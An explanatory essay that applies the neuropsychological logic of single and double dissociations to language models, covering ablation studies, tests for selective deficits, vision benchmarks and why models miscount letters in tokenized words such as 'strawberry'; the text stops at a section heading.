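# Inferring the internal structure of language models from patterns of selective failure

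## What a dissociation is, and what counts as a separable mechanism in a model

Cognitive neuropsychology studies the normal mind through the effects of brain damage. A stroke or head wound often impairs one ability but spares a closely related one, and since the 1960s psychologists have used such patterns to infer what parts a healthy mind must contain. Researchers now reason in the same way about large language models, because these fail unevenly too. A model can write a good essay and still miscount the letters in a word. Writing and counting may depend on different mechanisms, but it may also be that counting is harder, or that the model receives text in a form that hides the letters.

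A selective failure here means poor performance on one kind of task alongside good performance on others that seem comparable. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when one task is impaired and another spared in the same patient, and the term can also be applied to a single model. A dissociation on its own is weak evidence about internal parts, and psychologists had worked out why decades before anyone trained a language model.

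### Teuber's definition

Damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Suppose that a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that this would not be enough to show that the temporal lobes serve vision and not touch. The same tissue might serve both tasks, with the visual one more vulnerable to damage, which would be a "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". The philosopher Davies recounts this argument in *Double Dissociation* (2010).

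The worry had a precedent in Karl Lashley's work on rats, published in 1930. Destroying more than 15 per cent of a rat's cortex, in any place, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, but rats could lose as much as half and keep a simpler maze habit. Lashley thought both habits drew on the same tissue and the complex one needed more of it. Neuropsychologists now call a dissociation a resource artefact when it arises because two tasks depend to different degrees on one shared resource.

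Teuber therefore asked for a second patient. In a double dissociation, as he defined it, patient A performs normally on Task I (touch, say) and poorly on Task II (vision), while patient B, whose lesion lies somewhere else, performs normally on Task II and poorly on Task I. The argument then goes in steps:

1. A fails at vision, so vision depends on a region that includes the site of A's lesion.
2. B does not fail at vision, so that region does not extend to the site of B's lesion.
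3. B fails at touch, so touch is not a task that survives any injury, and its survival in A needs some better explanation than its being easy.
4. The likeliest explanation is that touch does not use the tissue that A lost.

By symmetry, vision does not use what B lost.

Two memory patients show how much step 3 adds. After surgery on his temporal lobes, a man known as HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, though he could still repeat six digits in order. The prevailing theory of the 1960s could explain this. It held that long-term storage used everything short-term memory used and something more, so HM could have lost only the additional part. Another patient, KF, could repeat only the first of two digits yet learned new material at a normal rate. His normal learning would not have been possible if everything had to pass through short-term memory on its way to long-term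 storage. More patients like HM could not have exposed this problem, because the theory already explained their pattern.

Teuber called a double dissociation "conclusive proof", but that was too strong. Davies treats the argument as an inference to the best available explanation. Cognitive neuropsychologists have also dropped from the definition the requirement that the two lesions lie in different places, because they study the components of the mind, wherever in the brain these may be.

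### Two patients and two routes for reading

The best-known example comes from English spelling. *Mint* follows the usual correspondence between letters and sounds, but *pint* does not, so a reader has to know the word to say it correctly. *Slint* is not a word, so nobody can know it, but any practised reader can sound it out.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), compares two patients with acquired reading disorders. KT read 100% of regular words and non-words, but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words. Either result alone is open to the vulnerability objection. Irregular words might just be harder than non-words, which would explain KT's errors, or non-words might be harder than irregular words, which would explain WB's, but both cannot be true at once.

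The two-route theory of reading aloud explains the pair. The lexical route looks up a whole written word in a mental store and retrieves its pronunciation. The non-lexical route assembles a pronunciation from rules that link letters to sounds. Both routes give the same answer for *mint*, but only the lexical route can get *pint* right, and only the non-lexical route can produce a pronunciation for *slint*. A reader with a damaged lexical route can still read regular words and non-words but stumbles over irregular words, which is KT's pattern (surface dyslexia). If the non-lexical route is damaged instead, the reader keeps both kinds of real words but loses non-words, which is WB's pattern (phonological dyslexia).

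The theory also explains why both patients could still read regular words, since either route can handle them. It predicts that a reader who has to rely on the rules will pronounce *pint* to rhyme with *mint*, and people with surface dyslexia characteristically make errors of this kind. The theory fits the extent of the damage less closely. KT still read nearly half of the irregular words, so the lexical route cannot have been lost completely, and Davies notes that the most extreme forms of the two disorders, with one route abolished and the other intact, never occur in real patients. Later modelling showed that other designs can also produce both disorders, so KT and WB support the two-route theory but do not prove it.

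### What the inference assumes about people

Davies sets out three assumptions behind arguments of this kind. The first, modularity, is that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. The second, subtractivity, is that brain damage removes or weakens components but adds none, and that the intact ones work as before, as far as the loss allows. A patient may still find a workaround that uses intact components in a new way without violating this assumption. The third, universality, is that all healthy people share the same architecture, so they may differ in how efficiently a component works but not in whether they have it.

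The reading case depends on all of these assumptions. If the mind had no components, KT could not have lost one. If damage could add parts, KT's perfect non-word reading might come from something that developed after the injury, and it would not be evidence about healthy readers. Combining the two cases requires universality, because KT and WB were different people and neither was compared with an undamaged copy of the same brain.

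### The parts of a language model

How well these assumptions hold in a trained network depends on how language models are built. A model receives text as tokens, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes as words or sub-word units, and is trained to predict the next token. It gets no separate input for each letter inside a token, which makes letter counting an awkward test case.

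Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a long list of numbers for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the lists and adds its output to them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, use the now standard division of work, in which attention heads move information between positions and feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process the information at each position separately. The units inside MLPs are called neurons. At the end, the model turns the list at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

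The next word after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" should be *Mary*. For the model to produce it, its attention heads have to carry that name from the start of the sentence to the end.

Ablation, which some researchers call a lesion, means disabling a component and observing what fails. Researchers may set the component's activity to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or swap in its activity from a different input. Unlike a neurologist, the researcher knows exactly where the damage is, can undo it, and can then damage the same network in a different way. Because the location is known, researchers can restore the clause about lesion sites that psychologists dropped from Teuber's definition.

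### The same assumptions in a trained network

The method assumes modularity when it is applied to people. Researchers can measure modularity in a network, but the result depends on what they count as a part.

The strongest evidence for it at the level of neurons comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They took six models and 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and estimated how much every feed-forward neuron contributed to each task. The most important 0.1% of neurons for each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. They then ablated the top neurons for one task and tested the model on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks shared a domain and 2.5% when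 they did not. Nobody designed the models to divide up like this. The separation is stronger in some domains than others. Ablating language neurons reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains, whereas ablating social reasoning neurons reduced it by 7.9% on other social reasoning tasks and by 2.0% on tasks in other domains.

Looking at individual neurons can also miss a real division between mechanisms. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input step by step, on 11 simple cognitive tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, ablating the neurons that seemed to belong to each task produced no double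 dissociation, with a strength score of 0.00. Saha and colleagues then ablated subspaces, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. The score rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when they allowed a looser kind of pattern. The two tasks had separable mechanisms even though no neuron belonged to only one of them.

A failure to find dedicated neurons does not show that two tasks share a mechanism. A search over all possible patterns has many more chances to find a separation than a search over neurons, so Saha and colleagues test the separations they find on data that the search did not use. They report a similar split between syntax and meaning in language models, but they measured it mainly by which sentences lie close together in each subspace, which is less direct than watching a task fail.

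Subtractivity can fail in an ablated network because the remaining parts may not behave as they did before, even though, without retraining, they are the same parts. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, discuss the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied language model. Three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for the right name. In the intact model, the right name outscores the wrong one by 2.57. Ablating all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. The small change could be misread as evidence that the three heads hardly matter.

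Gong and colleagues describe the eight as dormant backups that the damage activates. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this. In their account, the compensating parts were already acting as counterweights in the intact model, pushing against the answer in proportion to the signal from upstream. Removing the signal also removes the push, so the score recovers. To test this, they gradually weakened the signal. A dormant backup should do nothing until some threshold and then jump, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion throughout. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 internal directions they examined responded in proportion (52 as counterweights and 16 by reinforcing the signal). So did seven of the ten heads they could test on the GPT-2 name task, all as counterweights. These results are good evidence for the counterweight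 account, though they don't show that it explains all compensation.

The dispute matters less for subtractivity than it might seem, because the network gains no new part on either account. Both accounts also leave the same practical problem, which is that the spared task in any dissociation may have survived the ablation either because it never needed the component or because something else in the network compensated for the loss.

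Universality is the assumption that holds up least well. Interpretability researchers, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, have a version of it, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar internal circuits. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training. A single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task in one run, while another run needed five. The two models scored 99% and 97% on the task, so the difference hardly showed in their behaviour.

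For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small transformers up to 50 times from different random seeds and matched each head to its closest counterpart in every other copy. The heads differed most in the middle layers. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer adds to, was comparatively stable. So were the heads when training included weight decay, a common technique for keeping weights small. Separately trained networks may therefore share some internal organization, as people are assumed to, but at a coarser level than the single head.

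A researcher can ablate one component in a model, restore it, and ablate another, obtaining both halves of a double dissociation from the same network. This was not possible with KT and WB. Sawant and Krejčí write that without universality the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed, but that is too pessimistic for dissociations, which require universality only when the conclusion is meant to hold for other models or when the two halves come from different models. The second case is common with intact models. If one model fails at letter counting and another fails at something else, the pair looks like a double dissociation, but nobody has removed anything from either model, and the two may never have had the same parts.

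### Three strengths of conclusion

A pattern of selective failure can support conclusions of different strengths, and it is easy to move from a weaker conclusion to a stronger one without new evidence.

The weakest claim is that one task needs something the other needs less of or doesn't need at all, such as more steps, more precision, or information about spelling. A model that writes well but miscounts letters supports this claim, provided the failure is real. Lashley's two mazes support it too, which shows how little we can infer from it about parts.

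A stronger conclusion is that some component serves one task and not the other. Such a component is a separable mechanism, and removing it harms the first task but not the second. It may be an attention head, a group of neurons or a subspace. Sometimes only one of the tasks has a component of its own, as in the old theory of memory, where long-term storage had one and short-term memory did not. The two tasks can also share many other components. In Max Coltheart and colleagues' computer model of the two-route theory of reading, both routes begin with the same letter detectors and end in the same system for speech sounds. KT and WB differ in the stages between those two.

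The strongest conclusion to draw from a double dissociation is that the two tasks run on largely separate machinery. Davies calls complete separation the "simplest and boldest" explanation. Finding one dedicated component for each task is not enough to support it, because one also has to show that the tasks share little machinery. The results of Han and colleagues partly support separation between language and reasoning, since they cover many tasks and the cross-domain damage is slight. However, their neuron counts leave out the attention heads. Even two tasks from the same domain had only 12.9% overlap among their top neurons, so low overlap alone cannot show that two tasks depend on different abilities.

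## Checking that a failure is real and selective

A model may fail one task because it misread the instructions and succeed at another because the answers were in its training data. The failed task may also be harder. Researchers have to rule out these possibilities before drawing any conclusion about mechanisms, and the tools for doing so come mostly from psychological testing.

### Measuring both abilities

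Every test requires abilities besides the one it is meant to measure. To compare the lengths of two lines in a picture, a model must also understand the question, work out which line is which and answer in the required form. If it fails several length tests that differ in these other requirements, the most likely cause is trouble judging length. If it fails only one of them, the cause could be anything in that test. Researchers should also vary the wording, since a failure that disappears when they rephrase the question was probably not a failure of the ability being tested.

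Successes need checking too, because language models train on much of the public internet and a high score on a published test may reflect remembered answers. If the training data included only one of two tests, the scores could show a dissociation between abilities that the model has to the same degree. Researchers can avoid this by writing new items, generating them with a program, or using material that has never been online.

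Scores at either extreme hide differences between models. A model that gets everything right on an easy task may still be weaker at it than other models, but the test is too easy to show this. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, a 2025 evaluation of vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, has the opposite problem. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored barely above chance on two visual tasks that people find trivial. These scores show that the models fail, but they are too close to chance to show whether one model is worse than the others.

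### A worked example

To allow for differences in difficulty, researchers give both tasks to a comparison group. Suppose that a group of reference models averages 96 on task A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 62 on task B, with a standard deviation of 10. (The standard deviation measures spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 95% of scores lie within two standard deviations of the average.)

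One model scores 95 on task A and 60 on task B, a gap of 35 points. Task B is harder for the reference models too, and their average gap is 34 points. Compared with them, this model is half a standard deviation below average on A and a fifth of a standard deviation below average on B, so it has no selective deficit.

Another model scores 95 on A and 40 on B. Its score on A is just as ordinary, but its score on B is 2.2 standard deviations below average, and only about 1.4% of models would score that low. Clinicians commonly treat a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a significant impairment. By that standard, the model has a selective deficit.

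Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, argue that researchers must know how strongly the two measures correlate to judge how unusual the gap between them is. The averages do not show this correlation. A model that does well on only one of the two tasks is unusual if models that do well on A nearly always do well on B, but common if the tasks are unrelated.

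The model's two scores differ by 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7 standard deviations. Across the reference group, such differences have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r), where r is the correlation between the tasks. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, dividing 1.7 by that figure shows how unusual the gap is.

| Correlation between A and B | Standard deviation of the difference | Size of this model's gap, in those units | Share of reference models with a gap at least this large, in either direction |
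|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 0.7% |

The score of 40 is low in every row. But if the tasks are uncorrelated, nearly a quarter of the reference models have a gap this wide, so the gap needs no special explanation.

Bates and colleagues show why the correlation between measures matters with an example of two men, Fred and Charlie, one of whom is a criminal known only to be "very unusual". Charlie has extreme scores on two measures and Fred has moderate ones. If the measures are independent, Charlie is the natural suspect. If they correlate at 0.90, Fred is, because Charlie's scores go together as expected and Fred's do not. In two large samples of patients from a hospital in Rome, Bates and colleagues found that ignoring the correlation could miss many dissociations, especially between closely related measures. Unreliable tests cause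 the opposite error, because random noise weakens the correlation between scores and makes more patients seem to have a dissociation when they have none.

The choice of reference group also matters. Healthy people often score close to 100% on clinical tests with hardly any spread, so their scores give little information about how the tests behave when ability declines. Bates and colleagues therefore prefer a large group of patients whose scores vary. If a reference group of language models mixes small models with large ones, almost any two tasks will correlate, because the large models do better at both. The group is also likely to be small. With only ten models, the estimates of the average and spread are uncertain, and the standard correction for this raises the 1.4% in the example to about 3%. Several models from one developer may also share so much training data that they hardly count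 as separate cases.

### Clinical vision tests for models

Researchers can also compare models with people, for whom psychologists have decades of test scores. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) summarises work in which Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs did this for vision. They gave 51 tests to three leading models of late 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of these, 29 came from batteries that clinicians and researchers use to assess vision, and 22 came from a toolbox based on classic findings in experimental psychology. Published human scores existed for 24 of the 51 tests, and the researchers recruited 60 adults online to take the other 27.

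Most of the pictures could not have been in the training data, because the researchers had either generated them with a program or scanned them from clinical booklets that were not available online. They sent each item to the model separately, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

Of the 50 tests with a usable human standard deviation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored more than two standard deviations below the human average on 18, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did on 16. If scores follow a bell curve, a healthy adult would be expected to score that low on about one. The deficits were concentrated in tests that people find easy, such as comparing the lengths of lines or matching unfamiliar shapes. On object recognition tests, the models on average did slightly better than people.

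One comparison within the study holds the material nearly constant. The models named single letters and simple shapes as well as people did, but were considerably less accurate when the same letters and shapes overlapped. Neither ignorance of the letters nor the answer format can explain this drop.

Other comparisons are less well matched. Most of the naming tasks were in the object recognition group, so the models' advantage there may partly be an advantage at naming. One battery had only five items per test, so a single mistake lowered the score by 20 percentage points. The researchers also used one fixed prompt for each type of task, as a clinician would, and didn't check whether another wording would have helped.

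Tangtartharakul and Storrs infer that a system can recognise complex objects without acquiring the basic visual concepts that people pick up untaught. The reasoning resembles that in the case of KF, who learned normally despite his poor short-term memory. If recognising a bear required the ability to compare two lines, models that can't compare lines should also fail to recognise bears. Finding models that recognise bears but can't compare lines is good evidence against that kind of dependence, but it doesn't show that the models lack information about lines. Tangtartharakul and Storrs cite work by Huang and colleagues on open models, which suggests that the component that encodes the picture captures enough information about lengths and positions, but that the component that writes the answer uses this information poorly.

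What counts as selective here also depends on the comparison with people. The three models had very similar profiles, with correlations above 0.79 across the tests. If the researchers had compared each model only with the other two, none would have stood out, and line comparison would have looked like a hard task for models, as task B was in the worked example. The study therefore shows that these models differ from people, but not that any one of them lacks something other models have.

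### Whether newer models still fail

Those three models are now obsolete. A year later, *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested their successors on 388 questions about basic visual skills, such as following a line through a tangle or spotting the odd one out. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults.

In their detailed results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview found the odd one out in 56.3% of cases and GPT-5.2 in only 9.4%, but GPT-5.2 was better at tracing which points a line connects, with 31.6% against 13.2%. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, but the percentages imply that the line-tracing test had about 19 questions, so GPT-5.2 led by only three or four answers. Both models also scored far below the 89.5% that people reached on that test. The reversal should be tested on more questions before anyone tries to explain it.

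Within months the overall scores had risen steeply. Kimi (2026), a brand of the Chinese lab Moonshot, announced its model Kimi K3 with results for five models on the same benchmark, ranging from 81.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 90.5% for Claude Fable 5. These models could write and run Python code while answering. A program can measure a line in pixels, so a high score might come from better vision or from a way around poor vision, as when a patient counts floor tiles to judge distance. To tell which, a researcher would have to give the same models the same questions without the code.

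Other visual failures persist. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 models on pictures in which the viewer has to assemble a hidden word, animal or face from scattered or misleading parts. The models averaged 18.7% on these pictures, with a best score of 29.7%, but averaged 78.4% on ordinary photographs of animals. Seven people scored 66.4% on a sample of the hidden figures. The photographs are a good control because two of the 12 kinds of puzzle are versions of the same photographs, redrawn as grids of typed characters or sparse black-and-white patches. Part of the human advantage comes from selection, because Pu and colleagues discarded pictures whose hidden content people could not recognise but applied no such filter for models. That bias is unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 50 points.

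### Rare tasks and rare answers

Storrs suggests that the models' training explains their visual weaknesses. Captions on the internet often name objects but seldom describe the exact length or position of a line. If so, the models do badly on tasks that were rare in their training. This is an alternative to any explanation based on separate mechanisms, because a single mechanism could perform a common task well and a rare one badly.

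The best-known evidence comes from McCoy and colleagues' *Embers of Autoregression*, summarised in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text will favour probable text even when probability is irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. Each message has only one correct solution, so the probability of that solution should not affect accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

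GPT-4 decoded half of the probable messages, and it is hard to see how it could have done so by guessing at likely sentences alone. It therefore had some ability to decode the cipher, which the probabilities it assigned to text helped or hindered. Someone who had tested only improbable messages might have concluded that it had no mechanism for the cipher.

In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It was still more accurate on probable outputs than improbable ones, and reached the probable ones with less reasoning, so training for reasoning had reduced the effect without removing it. Since o1 is two years old, the result is only weak evidence of how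 large the effect is in current models.

A researcher can separate the effect of rarity from the ability in question by varying both. If a model succeeds at rare items of task A but fails at common items of task B, the difference in frequency can't explain the result. If the failed task is always the rarer one, as with captions about lines, rarity remains a possible explanation. The model may have seen too few examples in training to form a mechanism that it could have learned from other data.

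### Errors that people make too

People also fail unevenly, and a researcher who never tests them may mistake a human error for one peculiar to models. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The soup should get colder because it is not on the stove. Both people and models tended to get this wrong, though both did well when the soup was on the stove.

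People answered 71% of the problems correctly. The model that best matched them, Gemma 4 12B, scored 61%, and its performance across the types of problem correlated with theirs at 0.89. Both did worse at reasoning about compass directions when the landmark was a painting than when it was a city. Without the comparison to people, a researcher might have taken the model's trouble with paintings as a sign that it lacked any general grasp of direction.

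Small changes in wording had large effects. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people realised that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. Guessing between two possible answers would produce about 50%, so a score under 1% means that people consistently interpreted the situation differently. Perhaps they assumed that Ali was about to cook the stew. A test with only the stew item would have measured that assumption, so testing an ability requires many items with different content.

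To check that the human errors were more than lapses of attention, Studdiford and Lupyan also had a second group of 70 people retry the problems they had missed. These people tended to make the same mistakes. Rare wording did not fully explain the resemblance between human and model answers either. The models' answers still predicted the human ones after the researchers controlled for how common the three-word sequences were and how improbable the text was under GPT-2.

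They conclude that people and models both reason about such events largely by matching patterns. They have direct evidence for this in the models, which became much less human-like when the attention heads that responded most to a problem's particular content were ablated, but not when those that responded to its abstract structure were. For people they have only the answers, and different mechanisms can produce similar mistakes. The answers of the most accurate models also followed the human pattern less closely. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both better than people.

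### An intact model has lost nothing

Even a failure that passes all these checks differs from those of KT, WB and the other patients whose cases established the method. Those patients had lost abilities they once had, whereas a model that cannot compare two lines never had that ability. Its failure is therefore less like an injury than a developmental disorder, in which a child does not acquire an ability that others do.

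Psychologists disagree about whether selective failures in developmental disorders can be used to infer the mind's normal structure. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, argue that this inference assumes that when one ability fails to develop, the rest of the system develops as it would have anyway. They call this assumption Residual Normality. A similar assumption is often reasonable after a stroke in adulthood, because the other parts had already formed. During development, other parts may compensate for the missing one, or grow differently because of it. In their simulations with small neural networks, the same kind of damage could have very different effects depending on whether they inflicted it before or after training.

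Their main real-life example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs spatial abilities. People with the syndrome score in the normal range on standard tests of face recognition, and some researchers concluded that their face recognition system had developed normally. Closer testing suggested that they reach those scores in an abnormal way. They did better with faces they could identify from a single feature than with faces they had to identify from the arrangement of features, whereas a comparison group showed no such difference. Their brain responses to faces were also unusual.

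In 2001, Jackson and Coltheart defended the standard method by arguing that researchers can ask what is wrong with a system now without asking how it came to be that way. A child and a stroke patient who both struggle to read non-words may have the same faulty route for sounding out letters, whatever the cause. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith accept that researchers can study the present fault separately from its cause, but argue that the child's route for reading whole words may also have developed abnormally, even if the child scores normally on real words.

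A published reply, *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2002), goes further in defending the method, arguing that there is no evidence of a fundamentally different architecture in any developmental disorder and that the available evidence supports Residual Normality. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's response, *Residual normality* (2002), maintains that explanations of developmental deficits need a realistic theory of development. The simulations prove only that Residual Normality can fail, so the critics are right to demand evidence from children. But the Williams syndrome findings provide such evidence, at least against taking a normal score as proof of a normal mechanism.

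The cautious view applies more strongly to language models. All parts of a model learn together from the same training signal, and none is specialised for faces or grammar beforehand, so the other parts can readily develop around a weakness. It still makes sense to ask Jackson and Coltheart's question about the present state of the system, but the answer has to cover the model's successes as well as its failures. The model may produce those successes in an unexpected way, as the models with Python may have done on the visual puzzles. The comparison with children is also imperfect, because a child with a disorder departs from typical development, whereas a model that fails at line comparison may be typical of models.

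*Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, a commentary by McClelland and Lupyan on the 2002 article, shows that the standard reasoning can go badly wrong in the developmental case. They trained a small network to produce the past tense of English verbs, both regular (*like*, *liked*) and irregular (*go*, *went*). Normally it got both kinds entirely right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of the regular verbs but only 22% of the irregular ones. They then trained another copy with all its connections in place but hid the regular ending from it 60% of the time, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing the final sound of *liked*. That copy learned 97% of the irregular verbs but only 38% of the regular ones.

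The two copies form a double dissociation, even though the network used a single mechanism for regular and irregular verbs. The usual inference, that the two kinds of verb have separate mechanisms, would therefore be wrong here. McClelland and Lupyan don't offer the simulation as a realistic model of any child, but it doesn't have to be one to show that the inference can fail. The copy that failed at regular verbs had an intact mechanism but had not received the information it needed.

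## Spelling and letter counting: does the fault lie in the tokens?

For a time, even the largest language models answered that *strawberry* contains two r's, an error that became the best-known selective failure in the field. Most people attribute it to the input. A model receives tokens rather than letters, so on this view it has no letters to count, much as McClelland and Lupyan's network failed at regular verbs because they had withheld the regular ending from it. If that is the whole explanation, researchers can learn nothing from the failure about how a model's internal parts divide their work.

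### How *strawberry* becomes tokens

Most current models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single characters, finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large sample of text, and merges them. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives 50,000 to 200,000 tokens as the size for a typical model. Common words usually end up as single tokens and rarer ones as several pieces.

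GPT-4's tokenizer splits *strawberry* into *str*, *aw* and *berry* when no space comes before it, as Rabe, Clymo and Dong show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). Small changes alter the split. For example, putting the word in capitals after an apostrophe produces *'S*, *TR*, *AW*, *B* and *ERRY*. The paper lists 16 variants, which involve 22 different tokens.

The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. This input doesn't explicitly state that *berry* has five letters or that two of them are r, which is why Barolo and many others blame tokenization.

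This doesn't make counting impossible, however. *Strawberry* is its three tokens placed end to end, so its r's are the r's of those tokens added together, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves for the general case:

r's in *strawberry* = r's in *str* + r's in *aw* + r's in *berry* = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store a table of how many times each letter appears in each token, then add up the counts for the tokens in a given text. Experiments are needed to test whether models learn anything like this table and whether they use it.

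### Four explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation, *missing letters*, is that the model has no information about the letters in its tokens. A second, *unretrieved letters*, is that the model has this information but doesn't use it unless it first writes the word out letter by letter. A third, *weak counting*, is that the model counts poorly, whatever it is counting. A fourth, *too little practice*, is that training contained too few questions of this kind for the model to learn how to answer them.

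| Test | Missing letters | Unretrieved letters | Weak counting | Too little practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing the letters with spaces between them | Errors disappear | Errors disappear | Errors remain | Errors remain unless training covered similar lists |
| Spelling the word aloud | Spelling fails | Spelling succeeds, and counting improves afterwards | Spelling succeeds, but counting stays poor | Spelling succeeds if training included enough of it |
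| Counting things other than letters | Normal | Normal | Poor | Poor only for unfamiliar kinds of question |
| Splitting the same word differently | Smaller pieces help | Smaller pieces help | No effect | No effect, unless the new form makes the question unfamiliar |
| Using a model that reads characters or bytes | Errors disappear | Errors disappear | Errors remain | Errors remain until the model has practised |

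Putting spaces between letters helps under the first two explanations because each letter then gets its own token, which the model can match to the letter named in the question. These two explanations make different predictions only about whether the model can spell the word out, so a researcher who shows only that smaller tokens help cannot tell whether the model lacked information about the letters or had it and didn't use it. More than one explanation can be true at once, since a model may have poor information about the letters in long tokens and also count badly.

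### What an embedding contains

Researchers test whether a model lacks information about letters with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from the model's internal numbers. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained probes to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. The probes performed well above chance, and generally did better with larger models.

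Long tokens are more likely than short ones to contain any particular letter, so a probe could score above chance just by detecting length. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, removed this clue by matching the lengths of tokens with and without the letter. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the accuracy above chance remained.

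To find out how a model can learn about letters it never receives, Sato and Sasano also trained small models on altered text. In one version they replaced every letter at random, which left no regular spelling, yet a probe still reached 58.2%. Tokenization itself carries information about letters. If the tokenizer merges b and c early, it will seldom leave a token ending in b next to one beginning with c, and a model can learn this pattern by predicting the next token. When they used a tokenizer of their own design on the randomized text, the probe scored 62.4%. They then swapped the tokens at random, which destroyed the pattern, and the score fell to 50.1%.

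Meaning helps too, because words that share a string of letters often share some meaning, as *dream* and *dreaming* do. Sato and Sasano removed this link by giving every token a random but consistent new spelling, and accuracy fell to 53.8%, compared with 66.7% for ordinary text.

These results rule out the strict form of the missing-letters explanation, although the information about letters is far from complete. In the model trained on ordinary text, probes reached 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters but only 62.3% on tokens of seven or more. A model also has to learn the same spelling repeatedly, because versions of a word that differ in details such as capitals or spaces can be separate tokens, each with its own embedding. Rabe and colleagues count 11 such tokens for *apple* in GPT-4's vocabulary.

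### Spelling aloud

Models can spell much better than their letter counting suggests. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four models of about 7 billion parameters three solved examples and then a single token of at least five letters to spell. Llama-3-8B spelled 94.41% of the tokens without a mistake, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86%. Each model had its own list of tokens, so comparisons between models are approximate. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, and none fell below 70% on any of the first five letters.

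The embeddings alone would not have been enough for this. In three of the models, probes could read the first letter from the embedding with over 80% accuracy, but they did worse with each later letter. Amber's embeddings revealed little even about the first letter.

Hiraoka and Inui then probed every layer just before the models produced each letter. In the three models that spelled better, probe accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dipped in the middle, and rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough layer, about 45% of the way through Llama-3-8B. In three of the four models, attention to the token being spelled also peaked at this layer. This suggests that the model retrieves the next letter from the token at that layer.

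The high accuracy in the last layers is less informative than it may seem, because a model about to write k must represent k near its output. The timing is more informative. Letters after the first become easy to read only partway through the network, when the model is already spelling.

This timing suggests why spelling first might help a model count. To answer immediately, the model has to fetch every letter and add up the matches in a single pass through its layers. If it spells the word first, it can fetch one letter per pass, and each letter then appears in the text as its own token. The spelling results therefore fit *Unretrieved letters* well, but they don't show that miscounts come from failed retrieval.

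### Is the right count already inside?

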